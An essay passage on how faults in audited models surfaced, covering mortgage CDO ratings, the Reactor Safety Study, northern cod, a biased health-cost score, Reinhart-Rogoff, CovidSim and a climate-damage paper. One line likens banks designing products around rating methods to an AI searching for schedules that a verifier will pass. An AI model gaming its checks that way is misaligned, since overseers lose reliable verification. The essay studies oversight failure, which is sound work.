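Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided the claims into layers called *tranches*. The lowest tranche took the first losses when borrowers defaulted, and the top one lost money only after defaults had wiped out the others. Rating agencies graded the tranches from AAA, the safest, down through AA and A to BBB and lower. Banks then pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage securities to create a type of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which they divided into new tranches. The agencies rated most of these new tranches AAA.

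The new AAA ratings depended on how often the BBB tranches would default together. Suppose a pool holds 100 of them, each with a 5% chance of defaulting, and the AAA tranche loses money if more than 25 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in ten billion. If all 100 default together in a national housing slump and none default otherwise, the chance is 5%. The agencies described cases between these two with a correlation, where 0 means the defaults are independent and 1 means the tranches always default together.

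MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, traced the origin of the number the rating agencies used. Mortgage securities had defaulted so rarely that Standard & Poor's (S&P) had little data for an estimate. In 2001 it chose 0.3, the value it also used for companies in the same industry. S&P had chosen 0.3 for companies partly because that value produced ratings similar to those from an older method. Moody's, the other dominant agency, arrived at about the same figure.

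In a simple model of this kind, the chance that more than half of a large pool defaults is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where p is each tranche's chance of default, ρ is the correlation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. S&P assumed that a BBB mortgage tranche had a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives about one chance in 800,000 that half the pool defaults. With 0.8 it gives about one in 500.

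The agencies described their methods in technical reports that anyone in the market could read. Critics attacked S&P's assumption that companies in different industries default independently, and mortgage specialists knew that fraud was spreading among lenders. But as far as MacKenzie could establish, nobody clearly saw the danger in the assumed correlation of 0.3. It looked cautious because losses on American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had a correlation of only 0.06, though house prices had not fallen nationally in those years.

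Around 2006, some specialists at one agency did test the figure, out of curiosity. They started with the mortgages underlying the tranches and estimated a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because their method was crude and rating these products was another group's job.

MacKenzie compares S&P's assumptions of June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

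| Rating | Assumed to default within three years | Defaulted by July 2009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

The correlation can't have been the only fault. Even at 0.8, the formula puts the chance of an outcome this bad at only one in 500, so the assumed default rates were probably far too low as well.

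The agencies also counted the same protection twice. Each mortgage security already contained loans from all over the country, which protected it against a local slump and improved its rating. Pooling these securities added little protection, because the remaining risk was a national slump. One department rated the securities, and another took those ratings as given when it rated the CDOs. Each department used a method that had worked for its own part of the task. For CDOs built from other corporate CDOs, a single department rated both levels and analysed all the underlying debts together. Banks therefore had less to gain from these products and issued far fewer of them.

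Banks designed their products around the agencies' methods, much as an AI searches for schedules that a verifier will pass. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that CDOs built from BBB tranches were very profitable at a correlation of 0.3 but would have been unprofitable at 0.5. In 2006, banks issued $308 billion of CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities, and the International Monetary Fund later estimated the losses on such products at $290 billion.

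### A reactor study that few people could follow

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. Its analysts broke possible accidents down into chains of component failures and combined the probabilities, which nobody had done for a whole reactor before. One official had wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the American Nuclear Society.

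The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission said in its press release that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Outsiders had sent in more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft study.

Misgivings in Congress led the commission to appoint a review group, which spent a year reviewing the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the general method and wanted regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error ranges were too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews for the electricity industry's research institute, agreed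 about the error ranges but argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high.

The reviewers found methods that were plainly wrong. Suppose two safety systems each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 10,000 demands. If one event always disables both, they fail together once in 100. For failures with a common cause, the study took the geometric mean of two bounds like these, which in this example is one in 1,000. Nothing about how a reactor works justifies that figure. The study even used the method for earthquakes, which shake the whole plant at once.

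Another error concerned the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, during which the last four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because their shared tank of compressed air ran out. The analysts treated that time as the average of a random process, which gave a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues note that by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next one.

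The study was hard to audit even after it was published. It was almost a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index, and the reviewers called it "inscrutable". Most people with the skills to check it worked in the nuclear industry and had reasons to withhold criticism. One outside critic counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 remained in the final version.

In January 1979 the commission accepted the criticism. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's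 Commission on the accident found that regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

The Reactor Safety Study had listed small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. The detailed analysis was therefore more useful than the headline figure, but few people read the analysis.

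*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found that WASH-1400's probability for such a release was consistent with one accident in about 400 reactor-years of American operation. This only weakly supports WASH-1400, because inspections in the 1980s showed that about half the core had melted. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies only a 2% chance of one within 400 reactor-years.

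### Catch rates and the northern cod

Canadian government scientists estimated the number of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador each year, and the government used the estimate to set a catch limit. For older generations of fish, the scientists could work backwards from the catch. If boats had landed 50 million cod born in 1975, there must have been at least that many to begin with, plus those that died naturally. Cod still in the sea couldn't be counted this way, so the most recent estimates, which mattered most for the catch limit, depended on research surveys and commercial trawlers' hourly catch.

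Catch per hour can stay high while a fish stock collapses. Suppose the cod gather in 100 dense schools, and trawlers use sonar to go from one to the next. If 70 schools disappear, the trawlers can still catch as much per hour from the other 30. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, say that relying on commercial catch rates was a major reason the stock was overestimated. They also blame optimistic long-term forecasts, which encouraged the industry to build too much fishing capacity.

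Outsiders could read the assessments, and some objected. In 1986 three biologists working for inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling, argued that the government had overestimated the cod stock. New assessments also kept lowering the estimates for earlier years, a warning sign that people could recognize without knowing anything about cod.

In early 1989 the government's own scientists cut their estimate sharply. Under the usual rule, the catch limit should have fallen to about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000 to protect jobs in fishing communities. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The model's fault was a disputable assumption that reviewers had disputed six years earlier, but by 1989 the failure was in the government's decision on the catch limit.

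### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals use software to pick patients for programmes that offer extra care. One widely used algorithm gave each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with the medical records of almost 50,000 Black and White patients at a large hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

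The score predicted a patient's future medical costs, which the hospital used as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the share of qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer and its customers could inspect the program, and they knew that it predicted costs. A reviewer would have found no problem by checking the inputs for race, which the program didn't use, or by testing its accuracy, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The fault was the choice of what to predict, which corresponds to a wrong safety specification. The researchers were able to find it because they had records of how ill the patients were. When they worked with the developer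 on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the gap in illness shrank by 84%.

### Faults that people found once they had the model

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Reinhart and Rogoff reported that the economies of rich countries with public debt above 90% of national income shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper in favour of spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the figure from public data and obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet in 2013. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reported that a formula in the spreadsheet left out the first five countries in alphabetical order, from Australia to Denmark, and that some years of data were also missing. The paper's corrected average was growth of 2.2% a year.

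Much of the difference came from Reinhart and Rogoff's decision to give each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. Britain had 19 such years in their data, with average growth of 2.4%, and New Zealand had one, with −7.6%. Averaging the two countries gives −2.6%, while averaging the 20 years gives 1.9%. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting. Anyone with the file could confirm that rows were missing by looking at one formula, but they couldn't use the file to settle the argument about weights.

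Auditing CovidSim took more than access to its code. The British government relied partly on this epidemic model, from Imperial College London, when it imposed a lockdown in March 2020. The developers released a tidied version of the code some weeks later. Programmers soon noticed that runs with identical settings could give different results. This looked alarming but had little effect on averages over many runs.

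Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues found a more important weakness by running CovidSim repeatedly with different inputs (*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, 2021). Of its 940 parameters, 19 had the most influence on the results, and the model magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300%. Even with this uncertainty included, its predictions fitted the observed deaths poorly. Someone reading the code could see all 940 parameters but would have had little chance of identifying the 19 most influential ones.

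A case from 2025 shows how long a fault can last in a model that anyone can rerun. In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change* with their data and code. They used records from more than 1,600 regions to project that climate change would lower average incomes by 19% by about 2050, regardless of future emissions. A network of central banks adopted the work for the scenarios banks use to test their resilience.

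In August 2025, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* that much of the result came from faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic pointed out that Kotz and colleagues had treated neighbouring regions as too independent, which made their range of uncertainty too narrow. Kotz and colleagues retracted their paper in December 2025, although their revised estimate for 2050 was still 17%. The critics needed no special access, and leaving out each country in turn is a routine check. The criticism still took 16 months to appear, and by then the central banks were already using the model.

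### How the faults came to light

| Model | Who could inspect it | What revealed the main fault | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | Anyone, through published methods | Mass defaults | Disputable assumption about correlation, and default rates that were too low |
| Reactor Safety Study | Anyone with months to spare | A year-long expert review | Wrong statistical methods, and doubts about missing causes |
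| Cod assessments | Government scientists and outside critics | Falling inshore catches and later data | Disputable assumption about catch rates |
| Health score | The developer and its customers | Comparison with patients' illnesses | Disputable choice of what to predict |
| Debt and growth | The authors, and others from 2013 | Reading the spreadsheet | Wrong formula and disputable weights |
| CovidSim | The developers, and anyone from spring 2020 | Running it with varied inputs | Uncertain numbers |
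| Climate damages | Anyone | Running it without one country | Wrong data |

People found wrong formulas and wrong data by reading or rerunning the models. The most damaging faults in the table were assumptions that reviewers could see, such as the 0.3 and the catch rates. In experiments on fault trees and spreadsheets, inspectors overlooked what a model left out. In the cases in the table, people also accepted visible faults because the assumptions looked cautious or resembled earlier practice.

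The tests that exposed such assumptions used information from outside the model's text. The agency specialists went back to the mortgages, and Obermeyer and colleagues went to the medical records. An auditor who only reads the battery's formula is in the same position as most readers of the rating methods. Measuring the wire in the sheltered valley would check the formula against outside information, as the specialists did with the mortgages.

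### Failures are easier to remember than successes

These cases can't show how often inspected models fail, because people chose them for their failures. Suppose experts inspect 1,000 models and 20 of them later cause a disaster, while 60 of another 1,000 models that nobody inspected cause one. Inspection has cut disasters by two thirds, but someone who collects only disasters among inspected models still finds 20 cases in which it didn't help. To measure the value of inspection, researchers would also need data on the inspected models that worked and the models nobody inspected.

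People often forget that some rated securities held up in the mortgage crisis. By July 2009 only one in 1,000 of the AAA tranches built directly from subprime mortgages had defaulted, although the agencies had downgraded many of them. CDOs built from company loans used the same kind of correlation model and caused no comparable disaster. MacKenzie attributes this partly to luck. Easier credit let buyers take over larger companies, which were safer borrowers, and this seems to have offset looser lending terms.

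Selection can also hide failures. If house prices had risen for another ten years, the correlation of 0.3 would have been just as unfounded, but nobody would have written its history. An inspected model with a good record may be sound, or it may have a fault that conditions have not yet exposed.

The cases are better evidence of how these failures happen. One well-documented example is enough to prove that a wrong assumption can be published and go uncorrected through years of expert attention, or that two departments can each do their part correctly and still produce a wrong total.

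### What people would have done without the model

A model that failed may still have been better than the judgment it replaced. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and explicit rules predicted the same kinds of outcome, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. A rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, while an expert's answer can change with mood, fatigue or a striking recent case.

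The Reactor Safety Study compares better with regulators' judgment than its reputation suggests. Regulators who relied on their own judgment worried about large pipe breaks, while the chains of failures in the study pointed to small leaks and operators' mistakes. In the cod fishery, too, the decision-makers' judgment in 1989 was worse than the scientists' revised estimate.

Rules do worse when something happens that they don't cover. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema most Fridays, until the professor breaks a leg. An observer would notice the plaster cast, but the formula has no variable for it. During the Browns Ferry fire, the staff kept the reactor safe by improvising, an ability that Lewis and colleagues thought the study had probably underrated. But experts also make exceptions when they shouldn't, which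 may be one reason they do worse than rules on average.

Grove and colleagues' results are about accuracy, and they don't show that explicit rules are easy to audit. The researchers scored predictions against known outcomes, which doesn't require reading the rules. A rule can be accurate for reasons no reviewer could check, for example if it weights forty measurements in a way that happens to work. It can also be easy to read and wrong, like the 0.3. The health program predicted costs accurately and had a simple, known purpose, but only a comparison with a different outcome revealed the harm.

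Average accuracy also hides shared errors. If a formula for the battery beat experienced operators on 360 days of the year but was wrong on all five days of a heatwave, it would still win a comparison like those Grove and colleagues collected.

### How a published number can reduce scrutiny

A rating lets an investor compare two products without understanding either. MacKenzie describes how ratings "black boxed" the complexity of the securities, and how rules then made the ratings binding. In one survey, 74% of American fund managers had to observe a minimum rating for at least some of their purchases. These managers need to know whether a security is rated AAA, but they gain little from knowing how the rating was reached.

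Each investor also has a reason to leave the checking to others. Suppose a thorough check costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault, which would save each of 100 investors $1 million. Each investor's expected saving is only $50,000, so none pays for the check, even though their combined expected saving is $5 million. Publishing the method doesn't change this calculation, and it may make a check even less likely if every investor assumes that somebody else has already read it.

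The market for mortgage securities had once relied on investors in BBB tranches to check the mortgages. These investors stood to lose money early, and even in the early 2000s they could take as long as a week to study records of the individual loans. If they disliked what they found, they could demand changes before buying. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches, and the time for analysis had often shrunk to less than a day. The managers of the CDOs had to buy something to earn their fees, and under the rating agencies' correlation, the mixture looked safe.

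A trusted number can mislead even people who doubt what it is based on. In 2006 a group of traders at Morgan Stanley expected many American mortgages to fail. They bought insurance-like contracts that would pay out if $2 billion of BBB tranches defaulted. To cover the premiums, they sold similar contracts on about $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs made up largely of the same kind of BBB tranche. They were right about the mortgages but lost $9 billion. A trader in the bank's corporate CDO business would have recognized the position as an enormous bet on low correlation, but this group worked in a different section.

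The Reactor Safety Study's summary had a similar effect on policymakers and the public, most of whom read only that part of the study. Lewis and colleagues found that the summary understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the estimates. In response, the commission ordered its staff to send out the study only with the critics' report, and to state the wide uncertainty whenever they compared the study's overall results with other risks. An operator could do the same with the battery's certificates by printing the assumed range of heating numbers, and any unresolved objections to it, on every schedule that the verifier passes.
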